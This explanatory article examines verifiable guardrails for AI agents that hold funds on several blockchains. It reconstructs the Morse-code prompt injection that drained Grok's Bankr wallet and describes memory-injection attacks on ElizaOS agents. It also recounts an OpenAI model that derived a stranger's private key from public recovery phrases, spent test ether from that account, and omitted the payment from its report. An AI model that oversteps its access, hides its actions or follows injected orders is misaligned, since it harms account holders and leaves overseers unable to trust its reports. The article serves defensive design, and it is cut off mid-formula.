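# Verifiable guardrails for AI agents that act on several blockchains: what standards would be needed

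## What it takes to bound an AI agent that holds funds on several blockchains

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions on a user's behalf. Some agents now hold cryptocurrency accounts, often on more than one blockchain, and make payments from them without asking anyone first. A guardrail is a limit on such an agent that something other than the agent enforces, such as a daily spending cap that holds even when the model misreads its instructions. An instruction to be frugal is not a guardrail because it relies on the agent to follow it.

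Payments by AI agents are still modest. In *Agents are starting to operate real systems*, a newsletter from the venture capital firm a16z, Catalini, Crowley and colleagues estimate that agents pay about $1.6 million a month through x402, a protocol that attaches payments to web requests. Their estimate excludes wash trading and other artificial activity; Bloomberg had reported $24 million. The lower figure is easier to believe because a16z invests in this field and would gain from the higher one. The newsletter also notes that agents have no widely accepted way to prove whom they represent and what they may do, a problem that would get worse if more money were involved.

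### One agent on two blockchains

Suppose a user keeps 12,000 USDC on Ethereum and asks an agent to buy price data from a service that takes payment on Arbitrum, a second blockchain with lower fees. If the prices look right, the agent should then swap 10,000 USDC for ether on Ethereum.

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers. The participants group transactions into blocks, link each block to the previous one with a cryptographic fingerprint, and agree on the next block by a fixed procedure, so no central authority has to keep the ledger (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*). Ether is Ethereum's own currency, and its price floats. USDC is a stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth one US dollar. Most spending limits for agents are set in stablecoins, so they also depend on the stablecoin keeping its value.

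The user's money sits in an account, an entry on the ledger with an address and a balance. An ordinary Ethereum account is controlled by a private key, a secret number of 64 hexadecimal characters. The owner uses the key to sign transactions, which are orders to change the ledger. Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2* says there is no other way to change it. The guide compares the key to a password, but nobody at Ethereum can issue a new key the way a bank can reset a password. According to the Ethereum project's page *Ethereum accounts*, people hold keys rather than the cryptocurrency itself, which stays on the ledger. An agent with a copy of the key therefore has the same control over the money as the owner.

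The exchange where the agent will swap its USDC is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that runs when a transaction calls it. A program can also control a user's account, which is then called a smart account. The program can reject a correctly signed transaction that breaks its rules, whereas a valid signature is enough to authorize a transaction from an ordinary account.

To pay the data service, the agent first has to move some USDC to Arbitrum through a bridge, which typically locks or destroys tokens on one chain and releases or issues the same amount on another. Arbitrum receives a cross-chain message, which is a claim that something happened on Ethereum. A cross-chain verifier, which may be a company, a group of machines or a program, has to confirm that claim. If it confirms a false one, the bridge pays out tokens that nobody deposited.

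The bridge also has to decide how long to wait, because a recent transaction can still drop out of the ledger. Finality is the point after which everyone treats a transaction as irreversible. Edgington, who coordinates the work on faster finality at Ethereum, calculates that reaching it takes 16 minutes on average. Ethereum's validators, the computers that vote on blocks, need two rounds of voting, each of 32 slots of 12 seconds, so the minimum is 2 × 32 × 12 = 768 seconds. A transaction lands on average halfway through a round, which adds 192 seconds. Circle, the company behind USDC, offers two speeds for moving it between chains. The standard transfer waits for finality and takes around 15 minutes. The fast one waits for two blocks, about 20 seconds, but Circle charges a fee for it and caps the total amount in transit to limit the loss from a reversal.

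That second option shows that finality is a matter of degree in practice. *Finality Is in the Eye of the Behodler* (Abraham, Buterin and Zanolini, 2025) defines finality as a belief that something will not change, and that belief is better supported for coins that arrived three months ago than for coins that arrived ten seconds ago. Timing also differs by chain. A withdrawal from Arbitrum to Ethereum typically waits through a challenge period of about seven days, during which anyone may dispute the records that Arbitrum has posted. An agent on both chains therefore works with several definitions of when a payment is done.

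### Why mistakes cost more than with a web service

Agents already call web services routinely, and many of their errors there do little harm. An agent that queries a weather service about the wrong city can just query it again. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026) compares such calls with blockchain transactions and finds that they differ in nearly every respect that matters for safety. A web service usually issues a narrowly scoped credential that it can revoke, whereas a private key gives anyone who copies it full authority over the account. Once a payment to the wrong address is final, no operator can reverse it.

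The agent also operates in a hostile environment. Transactions often wait in a public queue before they enter a block, and other people's programs watch that queue for orders they can exploit. Many exchange contracts hold a pool of two tokens and set the price so that the product of the two balances stays constant. If the pool in the example swap holds 100,000 USDC and 50 ether, the agent's 10,000 USDC should buy 4.55 ether, ignoring fees. But the protocol's rules allow a sandwich attack, in which an attacker trades just before and just after the agent. The attacker sees the order coming and first buys ether with 5,000 USDC, which raises the price, so the agent gets only 4.14 ether. The attacker then sells the ether for about 5,970 USDC, for a profit of about 970 USDC.

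The contract would have cancelled this swap if the order had required at least 4.5 ether in return. A spending cap would not have helped, because the agent spent exactly the 10,000 USDC that the user had approved. Alqithami therefore treats the minimum amount received as a security setting, though it only limits the damage, since an attacker can still push the amount received down to that minimum.

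The AI model adds its own risks. Its output can vary between runs on the same input, and it is open to prompt injection, in which the agent treats text placed in its input as an instruction. The price data from the service on Arbitrum could contain such text. A hijacked agent can do more damage than a person who makes one payment to a bad address, because it can keep signing transactions until the account is empty.

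### Five patterns, and where a guardrail can enter

Alqithami's survey sorts the ways of connecting an agent to a blockchain by how much authority the agent gets. It started from 3,270 records collected between October and December 2025 and kept 317 studies, systems and standards, after discarding duplicates, off-topic work and anything with too little detail on how the agent and chain connect. It excludes most news reports and everything not in English, and Alqithami concedes that successful deployments are published more often than failures, so the survey is better evidence of how people design these systems than of how often they go wrong.

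In *read-only analysis*, the agent looks up balances and prices and reports them. It cannot sign transactions, so the funds need no guardrail against it. False data can still lead the user into a bad trade, and the survey's remedy is to query several independent sources and flag where their data differ.

In *simulation and drafting*, the agent composes the swap, tests it on a copy of the chain's current state and sends the draft to a person, whose signature is the guardrail. Ledger, which makes hardware devices that store keys, released a toolkit based on this pattern in July 2026. According to SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026), agents can read balances and draft transactions freely, but moving funds requires confirmation on the device, even if an attacker controls the agent's software. This protects the key but not a user who approves a bad draft,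 and someone who has to approve forty drafts a day will read the later ones less carefully.

*Delegated execution* lets an agent transact without the user approving each transaction. The user's smart account accepts the agent's transactions only if they fall within a permission, which specifies what the agent may do, within what limits and for how long. The agent often signs with a session key, which is a temporary signing key. The limits can cover which contracts the agent may call, which functions it may use on them, the amount per day and the frequency. Because the chain runs the check, a hijacked agent can lose no more than the permission covers, provided the code is sound.

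Much then depends on how well the user has defined the permission. Suppose it allows the agent to call the USDC contract but doesn't limit which functions the agent can use. The agent can then pay the data service, but it can also use the contract's "approval" function, which lets somebody else withdraw the account's tokens, up to the entire balance. Alqithami warns of this kind of gap, in which a list of permitted contracts omits the permitted functions.

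With *autonomous signing*, the agent sends its transactions to a signing service, which checks them against a policy, a set of machine-readable rules, and immediately signs those that comply. The key may sit in protected hardware, or several parties may each hold a share of it and produce a signature together. The guardrail is the policy check, which happens off-chain before signing, and it binds the agent only if nobody can produce a signature without the party that checks the policy. The survey describes this pattern somewhat inconsistently. Its detailed treatment calls for layered policy checks and a kill switch, but its closing comparison describes minimal transaction limits and heavy reliance on the agent's design and testing, which are not a guardrail on their own.

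In *multi-agent workflows*, one agent proposes the swap, others assess it and vote, and another with no discretion carries it out once a smart contract has counted enough votes. The guardrail is the vote-counting rule. Alqithami names collusion as the main danger, but a shared weakness seems to merit at least as much attention. If all the voting agents run on the same AI model, one piece of injected text may fool every one of them, in which case the extra votes add no protection.

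Romandini and colleagues divide agents differently, by whether the user gives them a question, an instruction or a goal. This describes what the software does but doesn't specify who holds the key. An agent pursuing a broad goal might only draft transactions, while one following a one-line instruction might hold the bare key. For setting limits, it is more useful to know where authority lies.

### Permissions, visibility and an audit trail

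Catalini and colleagues want crypto systems to set clearer limits on agents, improve visibility and give stronger guarantees about what agents can do. These requests involve three separate facilities. *Programmable permissions* are limits in code that some system enforces before a transaction takes effect. *Onchain visibility* means anyone can read the agent's transactions on the public ledger. An *audit trail* is a set of audit records, each linking the user's instruction, the permission, the policy check and the resulting transaction.

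Having one of these does not guarantee the others, though people who ask for one often assume it does. For example, a user might want to spend at most 100 USDC a day on data, and the agent might try to spend 400.

- If the agent holds the bare key, the payment goes through and the whole world can look it up. There is visibility, but no permission stopped the payment, and the ledger does not show that the user had asked for less.
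- If the agent trades inside an exchange, on the company's own books, the exchange may block the order under a limit the user has set. The permission works. Outsiders see nothing on any ledger, and if the exchange discards the request there is no trail either.
- If the agent pays on those same books with no limit in place, but its operator keeps a signed log of every instruction and payment, the user can later prove that the agent overspent. The money is gone.

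Partial combinations are also common. Alqithami notes that when several parties sign jointly with shares of a key, the result looks on the chain like any other single signature. The payment is public, but a reader of the ledger cannot tell whether it was made under a strict policy or none at all.

### What "verifiable" means

Calling a guardrail "verifiable" means little without specifying who can verify it, when they can do so, and what they have to trust.

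The cap of 100 USDC a day could be enforced in three places. In a smart account, anyone can inspect the code and the current limit before the agent spends anything, but has to trust the chain, the correctness of the code and whoever can change it. The cap could also run on a company's server, which is how Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, enforces trading limits for agents. The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* reports the company's statement that agents cannot bypass these limits. The user can look at the settings and see whether an order fails, but has to trust Coinbase about what the server does. In protected hardware, the signing machine can supply an attestation, a signed statement about which program it is running, which a third party can check. That third party has to trust the hardware's maker and still has to find out whether the program is sound.

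Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, put the matter in formal terms. They write a permission as a function

P : A × T × S → {allow, deny}

which takes an agent from the set A, a transaction from T and the current state of the blockchain from S, and returns a decision. The state has to be in there because most useful limits depend on what has already happened. For the data budget, the rule would be: allow transaction *t* in state *s* only if spent(*s*) + amount(*t*) ≤ 100 and the permission has not expired.

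A second function, V, accepts or rejects a transaction based on the proof attached to it. Xia and colleagues allow several kinds of proof: a cryptographic proof, a fraud proof (evidence, submitted by a challenger during a challenge period, that a posted result is wrong), a hardware attestation, and a "null proof", which means no verification at all. These differ in strength and also in timing. V can check a cryptographic proof before the payment is made, but a fraud proof helps only if the money is held until the challenge period ends, so it won't work for a data service that expects immediate payment.

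In this model, S contains the states of one blockchain, but the user in the example uses two. To hold total spending to 100 USDC, the rule would need the amounts already spent on Ethereum and Arbitrum, and a smart account on Ethereum has direct access only to the Ethereum amount. The Arbitrum amount has to arrive by cross-chain message, which is delayed and requires trusting a verifier. Without that message, the user can set a cap of 100 USDC on each chain, but the agent can then spend 200 USDC in total.

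None of this verifies the agent's judgment. Xia and colleagues observe that a simple rule-based trading program can be formally verified against its specification, but that current proof systems cannot do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Although nobody can prove that the agent will trade sensibly, it may be possible to prove that guardrails prevent it from losing more than a stated amount.

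### Drafts, standards and five questions

Many of the rules that would make such proofs portable between wallets exist only as drafts. A draft ERC (a numbered proposal for an application-level standard on Ethereum) or an Internet-Draft (a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards) can still be changed or abandoned by its authors. An adopted standard has a settled text, and independent developers have built it into their products, so a permission written for one wallet means the same in another.

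An ERC can be widely used before it is formally final. ERCs move from Draft through Review and Last Call to Final, and Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of the 13 aimed directly at AI agents had reached Final. They also found many drafts already running in production, and they list ERC-4337, the dominant standard for smart accounts, as still in Review.

Whether the thing at hand is a draft, a product or the wreckage of a theft, five questions bring out what protection a user has:

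1. **What is bounded?** It may be the amount spent, the recipients, the functions, the minimum received or the time.
2. **Who enforces the limit?** It could be a smart account, a signing service, a company's server or a person with a device.
3. **Who can check it?** The answer includes when they can check and whom they have to trust.
4. **How does the user revoke it?** Revocation, the withdrawal of a permission, takes effect on a chain only once that chain or the signer has processed it, and a hijacked agent can keep spending in the meantime.
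5. **Does it reach a second chain?** If so, something has to carry the limit, the running total and the revocation across.

If an agent holds the user's private key itself, nothing limits what it can do with the funds. Anyone can watch the spending, but the user can end it only by moving the funds to a new account before the agent moves them. The agent's authority extends to the second chain without a bridge, because the same key controls the same address on Ethereum and Arbitrum.

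## The Grok wallet transfer of May 2026

Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, had a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody at xAI managed. On 4 May 2026, a stranger got 3 billion tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000, out of the wallet by posting a coded message in public. Grok translated the message, and another AI system carried out the translation as a payment order. The stranger did not steal a key or find a flaw in a smart contract.

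That other system belongs to Bankr, a service that lets people trade and send cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences, including in posts on X. Bankr creates a wallet, which here means a blockchain account together with the service that gets its transactions signed, for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Bankr said in a statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. That is tolerable when only one person can post from the account, but Grok's account answers strangers all day, and its answers often contain whatever they asked for.

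### How a translation became a payment

The fullest reconstruction is CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, which draws on posts on X and the transaction itself. It has four steps:

1. Grok's wallet held a Bankr Club Membership. This is a non-fungible token (NFT), a token that exists as a single distinct item, and it widened what the wallet could do through Bankr.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code that contained a payment order.
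3. Grok posted a plain English translation, including the tag that alerts Bankr's bot.
4. The bot treated Grok's post as an order from the wallet's owner. It sent 3 billion DRB, the token of a project called DebtReliefBot, to the attacker's address on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum.

This was prompt injection, but Grok did nothing unusual. It routinely translates text, and it had no payment tool of its own to misuse. The order reached Bankr from the right account and in the right format. A filter on incoming messages could easily miss a payment order in Morse code, but a filter on Grok's replies would have checked the order in plain English before it was posted. CryptoSlate lists such a check among the controls that could have changed the outcome.

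Estimates of the loss vary with the token price used. BeInCrypto gives both "roughly $150,000" and a value near $174,000 at the time of the transfer, CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000. For 3 billion tokens, these estimates imply prices from 0.005 to 0.0067 cents per token.

The attacker sold the tokens quickly and deleted the X account within minutes. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, later reported that 80% of the funds had been returned, which leaves $30,000 to $40,000 outstanding on these estimates. The DRB Task Force, a group in the token's community, disputes that the attacker kept the rest as a reward for finding a bug. It says he offered to return 80% only after community members had obtained his personal details. If so, most of the money came back because he failed to protect his identity.

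### Two points on which the accounts conflict

Reports differ on whether the attacker gave the membership token to Grok's wallet. BeInCrypto and Rivera Campos (2026), in *How Grok got prompt-injected*, say the attacker did so before the attack, and the AI Incident Database says the same with a "reportedly". CryptoSlate says the attacker found the token already there. Bankr's quoted statement would be the best source, but it attributes the attack to prompt injection and leaves out how the token arrived. According to Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*, Grok itself posted that the attack followed the gift, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot's account of its own mishap may just repeat what people were posting about it. The ledger is a better source because it records the sender and date of a token's arrival in a wallet.

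The accounts also differ on what the membership did. Rivera Campos writes that it let the wallet bypass standard transfer limits. According to Bankr's undated support page on memberships, free accounts have no access to the agent by default, and a membership is one way to unlock it. By that description, the token gave the wallet access to the agent, and any spending limits were separate.

The sources also disagree about why Bankr's agent no longer ignored replies from Grok. 0xDeployer has explained that an earlier version ignored them to stop one language model's output from steering another, and that this block was not carried over when the agent was completely rewritten. *Indirect prompt injection*, by the security auditing firm Zealynx, claims that the team deliberately removed the block before launch. Zealynx bases this on the same founder's admission and offers no further evidence of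 intent, so Bankr's version is better supported, even though a company would naturally prefer to call it an oversight.

For a user, the two versions are nearly equivalent. The block was part of the agent's program, the rewrite omitted it, and users had no independent way to notice. If a smart account had enforced the rule, rewriting the agent would not have removed it.

Bankr has since put a stricter block on Grok, but the block doesn't cover other automated accounts on X that repeat what strangers send them. Bankr also points owners to a setting that disables orders from X replies, which would have stopped this attack. It recommends IP whitelisting as well, which restricts an API key (a credential that lets a program send orders to Bankr) to chosen internet addresses. BeInCrypto presents whitelisting as new, while CryptoSlate describes it as already available. It would not have stopped this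 attack, because the attacker's order came through a public post and used no API key.

### What the ledger recorded

The public record of the transfer is complete. Live Bitcoin News gives the transaction identifier, block number (45543997) and receiving address, so anyone can look up the amount, the two parties and the time.

None of this distinguishes the theft from a payment the owner wanted, because the signature was valid. The ledger does not record the Morse code, Grok's reply, the rules Bankr applied or why it accepted the order. That evidence was on X, where the attacker could delete it, so CryptoSlate could not examine the original message. Linking such a payment to the instruction behind it requires an audit record created at the time.

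The record also could not prevent the transfer. It was created when the transfer went through, so people watching the ledger could only trace the money. To stop the transfer, a limit had to apply earlier, when Bankr's software decided what to have signed, or in the account itself. Bankr says it does not hold the wallet's keys, but BeInCrypto reports that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer. Both can be true if another company keeps the key and signs at Bankr's request.

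### Which limits would have held

A limit on each transfer would have stopped this one. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 over any 24 hours. The page is undated, but since the transfer went through, either the limits came later or they did not apply to Grok's wallet. Even on the lowest estimate, the transfer was 300 times the limit, so an attacker held to $500 a day would have needed 300 days to take the same amount, with a new public post for each payment.

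A dollar limit, however, depends on knowing the token's price. Across the reported range, $500 buys between 7.5 million and 10 million DRB, a small enough difference for the limit to work. For an obscure token, the service may have a badly wrong price or none, and a price a hundred times too low would let through a hundred times the intended value. A cap in units of the token avoids this problem, but the user has to set one for every token.

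A list of allowed recipients would also have blocked the whole transfer, provided the attacker could not add an address. Bankr offers such a list with a waiting period, but it is off by default. A fixed list is inconvenient for people who often pay new addresses. If the agent may also swap tokens, an attacker can get around the list by issuing a worthless token and getting the agent to buy it through an exchange the owner has approved. Circle closes a different loophole in its wallets by also applying the recipient list to approvals of USDC and its euro stablecoin, so an agent cannot give an unlisted party the right to withdraw them.

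A delay would have been less certain to work. Bankr could have held large transfers for a day, and since the attack took place in public, somebody might have raised the alarm. But somebody would also have needed the power to cancel the transfer. Bankr's wallets have a pause setting that blocks every outgoing transaction, but it is of little use on a wallet that nobody looks after. A swap that waits a day also trades at a price the user never saw, so it makes more sense to delay payments to new recipients than to delay everything.

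The same pause and limits may have to cover several blockchains. According to Base's documentation, one Bankr wallet can hold and transfer funds on Base, Ethereum, Solana, Polygon and Unichain, so a written order that Bankr accepts can move money on any of them. A service that handles every order can in principle count them all toward one limit. According to Bankr's page, its wallet limits apply however the order arrives, but the page does not specify whether the daily total combines the chains.

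### Who may widen a permission

The remaining candidate is a rule that only the owner can widen a permission. Whether it would have helped depends on how the wallet got the membership token, which is disputed. If the attacker sent the token, the rule would have left the wallet without the extra powers. If the wallet already held the token, the permission was already too wide, and the rule would have changed nothing.

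Letting a gifted token unlock any new power for the agent would be a serious design error. Anyone can normally send a token to any address without the recipient's agreement, so holding one doesn't show that the owner wanted it, let alone that the owner wanted an agent to have more power over the account. A service can safely treat a membership as proof that someone has paid, but it should ask the owner separately before it widens what the agent may do.

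The rule also assumes that the owner is distinct from the agent. Bankr treated the X account as the owner, but a chatbot wrote this account's posts. If Bankr had also accepted changes to the wallet's settings through posts from that account, the attacker could have had Grok request a higher limit and then the payment. The owner needs to approve such changes through a channel the agent cannot use.

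Existing products attempt this in different ways. Circle emails the owner a one-time code to confirm each rule, which works unless the agent can read the owner's email, as many office assistants can. *Security and privacy*, from the exchange software developer Ekubo, describes a wallet whose agent interface cannot install a policy or change owner-only settings. If the policy changes, any automation set up under the old one stops until the owner reviews it. Ekubo acknowledges that on Windows and Linux, malicious software running under the same user account can retrieve the keys directly, and that prompt injection into an agent that can run code on the machine may be enough to start such software. A separate device for the owner's approvals would remove that route.

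Narrowing a permission needs less care than widening one. If an agent, or even an attacker, lowers a limit or pauses the wallet, the owner loses time and may miss a trade, but keeps the funds. A wallet can therefore reasonably apply reductions at once and hold increases until the owner approves them.

### Attacks that wait in an agent's memory

The attack on Grok's wallet worked immediately or not at all. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, a study led from Princeton University, tested attacks that can lie dormant until somebody makes an innocent payment. They describe everything an agent takes into account at a given moment as its context,

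c = (p, d, k, h)

where p is what users ask, d is outside data such as web pages or posts, k is fixed background knowledge and h is the history of earlier interactions. The agent's model assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions given c, and the agent takes the most probable one. An attacker adds text to one part of c so that a harmful sequence comes out on top. Grok's case involved two contexts in a row: the attacker's text entered Grok's as a request to translate, and Grok's answer then entered Bankr's as p, an order from the wallet's owner.

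The team first tried ordinary prompt injection on ElizaOS, an open-source agent framework whose bots together managed over $25 million. They gave an agent an X account and a wallet, then replied to it asking it to send 0.001 ether to their address. The agent did so, first on a test network and then with real ether on Ethereum. Marking outside text as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it stopped this simple version of the attack.

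It did not stop an attack through the agent's stored history. ElizaOS keeps one history for all users and platforms. On the chat service Discord, the researchers posted a message that imitated the format of stored history, included a false instruction about where to send funds, and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the rest. When a user later asked on X for a transfer of ether, the agent sent it to the attacker's address. In another test, the researchers wrote a false instruction directly into an agent's database, which diverted a transfer on a Cosmos test network. This attack is harder to carry out because it requires access to the database.

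To measure the problem, Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark called CrAIBench. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking a price and then placing an order, and 564 attacks that try to change a recipient, a token or a vote. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with three sets of instructions: a default, a warning about harmful instructions, and a requirement to ask the user before any financial transaction. Against Sonnet 3.7, injection through outside data almost never worked, while false memories still succeeded in 55.1% of cases.

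The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones resisted better, so the percentages are not estimates for current agents. The comparison also starts with a false memory already in place, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to plant one. An instruction to ask the user first could still fail in current agents, because if the model decides whether to ask, text that fools it can also convince it not to. One of the planted texts, for example, claimed that the user had already approved the action and that no confirmation was necessary.

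Training helped much more than instructions. The team trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a smaller open model, on 2,199 blockchain tasks with planted memories and 3,000 ordinary tasks. On a separate set of 31 single-step tasks, successful attacks fell from 103 of 121 (85.1%) to 2 (1.7%), and the model became slightly better at the tasks. The test did not cover longer tasks.

Patlan and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer better-trained models to recipient lists and manual confirmation, which they consider burdensome for the user. For an account with real money in it, the opposite preference seems better. If each attempt had an independent 1.7% chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.983⁵⁰, or about 58%. Repeated attempts on one model are not fully independent, so the true figure could be lower. A transfer limit caps the loss when an attempt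 succeeds, and training can reduce how often the limit is needed.

### Lobstar Wilde, an accident without an attacker

An agent can also empty its wallet when nobody is trying to rob it. Lobstar Wilde was a trading bot built by Nik Pash, an employee of OpenAI. On 22 February 2026, a user on X asked it for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to treat an uncle who had caught tetanus from a lobster. According to BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026), 4 SOL was worth about $310, and the plea was probably a joke. The bot sent 52.4 million LOBSTAR, a joke currency named after it, which was 5% of all LOBSTAR in existence. In a post that ForkLog reproduces, the bot wrote that this was everything it held.

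The bot put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars, while the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives a figure of $441,000. According to *AI bot’s tipping blunder*, the recipient made only about $40,000 by selling. The article also mentions speculation that the episode was a stunt to promote the token, whose price rose 32%.

The cause of the mistake is uncertain. HODL FM quotes an X user who argued that the bot meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misplaced the decimal point by three digits because LOBSTAR has six decimal places and USDC has nine. But USDC has six, while SOL has nine. The theory also relies on a coincidence, that multiplying the intended amount by exactly 1,000 gave the bot's entire balance.

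Defences against prompt injection do not correct a wrong amount, and a rule about widening permissions would not have applied because nobody widened any. A recipient list would have prevented the loss but also blocked the intended gift. A delay would have given Pash time to notice the error. A limit of $500 per transfer would have allowed the gift of 4 SOL and blocked the transfer of 52.4 million LOBSTAR.

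## The OpenAI model that spent from a wallet it had not been given

Bankr's agent and Lobstar Wilde both spent from accounts they were supposed to operate, so a transfer limit on those accounts would have worked. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI model instead paid for a transaction from a stranger's account. The tokens had almost no market value because they came from a test network. But no limit on OpenAI's own accounts would have stopped the payment, and the model omitted the payment from its final report.

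OpenAI described the incident in October, in a report titled *Using a funded test cryptocurrency wallet without authorization*. The press coverage draws on that report, so the facts come from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI has little reason to invent a failure of this kind, but it chose which parts of the model's records to quote.

### A task that needed money

The model belonged to the GPT-5.6 Sol family, the predecessor of OpenAI's current flagship. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* quotes its assignment, which was to update a prototype trading app and replace placeholder contract addresses with working contracts on Sepolia, a public test version of Ethereum. Developers use Sepolia to try out software before real money depends on it. Putting a contract there still requires a network fee in Sepolia's own ether, which developers usually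 get free from websites called faucets.

The instructions let the model deploy new contracts, which costs money, if it could not find suitable existing ones. But OpenAI "supplied no funded wallet", according to the report as quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, and gave no permission to spend from an account the model found by itself.

The model looked for existing contracts and then tried the faucets, but neither worked. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that it then wrote a script to check 362 addresses linked to public recovery phrases. A recovery phrase is a list of words from which wallet software computes an account's private keys, so whoever knows the phrase controls the account. One address held enough Sepolia ether, so the model computed the private key for that address, signed a transaction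 and deployed its contracts.

The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* reports that the model moved no ether to another wallet. The stranger's account only paid the fees, so headlines about robbery overstate what happened.

The model did the rest of the work carefully. According to Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else’s crypto wallet to deploy contracts*, it checked that the contracts worked, updated the app's records of them, and kept the order button limited to connecting a wallet and switching networks, as instructed. Someone reviewing the finished app would have seen that the model followed even minor instructions.

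### Doubts in the model's recorded reasoning

OpenAI keeps the model's chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before acting. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes several lines. The model wrote that the key was public, that the "funds could be stolen anytime", and then, "We can deploy!" It next wrote about whether using the funds was ethical, and justified doing so by calling them "effectively abandoned" and Sepolia ether "valueless".

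These arguments are weak. A publicly available private key makes an account easy to rob, but it doesn't show that the owner agreed to the spending. Engadget reports that the model also guessed, in the same reasoning, that somebody was using the account to collect ether from faucets automatically. If so, the account was not abandoned. Sepolia ether has little monetary value, but it was scarce enough that the model had just failed to get any. A developer who loses test tokens may also be unable to get more.

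The account held low-value funds on a test network, so this single case cannot show whether the model would have stopped if the account had held ordinary ether. Tom's Hardware suggests that the model probably did not realise it was misbehaving because it knew it was in a test. That seems too generous, since the model had raised the question of permission in its own reasoning. OpenAI's conclusion that a model can "substitute its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's ..." is better supported. Once the model had doubts about permission, only its own further reasoning could have stopped the payment.

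### A report that omitted the payment

The model's final response described the completed work but did not disclose that the model had found a funded account through a public recovery phrase and spent from it. Engadget describes this as hiding the act, while Tom's Hardware suggests that the model may have seen nothing left to explain once it had justified the spending to itself. The omission alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

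Other incidents make the innocent reading harder to accept. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that during its development, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote hidden notes reminding itself to conceal errors from users, and that some of the notes told it to invent missing data. In another case, a model found a programming key online, used it without permission and made up the figures it still could not get. OpenAI warned that its reports describe individual incidents and do not show how common they are, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*.

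The agent's motive makes no difference to an audit. An agent that writes its own audit record can leave out any part of it. Requiring agents to sign their reports would not solve this, because a signature proves who wrote a report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is complete.

A reviewer could easily have checked what the model did without relying on its report. The ledger records which account sent the transaction that created a contract, so the reviewer could have looked up who paid for each new contract and compared that address with the list of accounts the model was allowed to use. The list was empty, so any payer would have exposed the problem. Checking OpenAI's own accounts would have revealed nothing, because none of them was involved.

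OpenAI found the incident on 25 September, 91 days after it happened, while auditing earlier model runs, and published the report in mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page by then, most of them from May or June and found or disclosed months later. OpenAI marked two of the four newest as "critical", but not the wallet case.

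Since 16 September, OpenAI has published such cases under a voluntary scheme set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Gulf News reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, with no fixed timetable for complex ones. These targets do not shorten the time it takes to notice an incident, which accounted for most of the delay here.

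On the day of the incident, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a tendency towards "cheating and concealing misbehavior". METR found it reassuring that this behaviour had been detected, because that suggested OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies, and it credited the company's extensive monitoring of models in internal use. The wallet case is some evidence against that inference, because the model wrote out its doubts in plain words and they went unread for three months. By Engadget's account, however, the case came from a training run, so the monitoring that METR praised may not have covered it.

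METR also credits OpenAI with not training the model against its chain of thought. Such training would reward the model for keeping its intentions out of the text. The chain of thought is therefore useful evidence, but how fully it reveals the model's intentions depends on training choices that a person who hires a trading agent cannot inspect. A log of the agent's commands and network requests is more reliable if something other than the agent writes it and the agent cannot edit it.

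It is also unsafe to have another AI model do the checking. Forlini describes another June incident, in which a model bypassed access controls on a government website to download hospital data, and the automated grader marked some of the model's answers correct. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings. In training, a grader that misses a violation may reward it. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio making this argument about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the grader in the Sepolia run scored only whether the contracts worked, it would have rewarded the unauthorised payment.

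### Limits on an account and limits on an agent

The protections that wallet companies sell to users of AI agents mostly apply to the user's own account. Alchemy, which sells wallet software to developers, offers session keys with spending caps for each token, lists of permitted contracts, limits on network fees and expiry dates. The agent never holds the owner's key. These limits are sensible, and they all apply to transactions sent from the owner's wallet.

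The gap is easy to put in numbers. Suppose an agent can sign for *n* accounts, where account *i* holds a balance *B*ᵢ and allows the agent to spend at most *c*ᵢ a day. The most the agent can spend in a day is

min(*B*₁, *c*₁) + min(*B*₂, *c*₂) + … + min(*B*ₙ, *c*ₙ)

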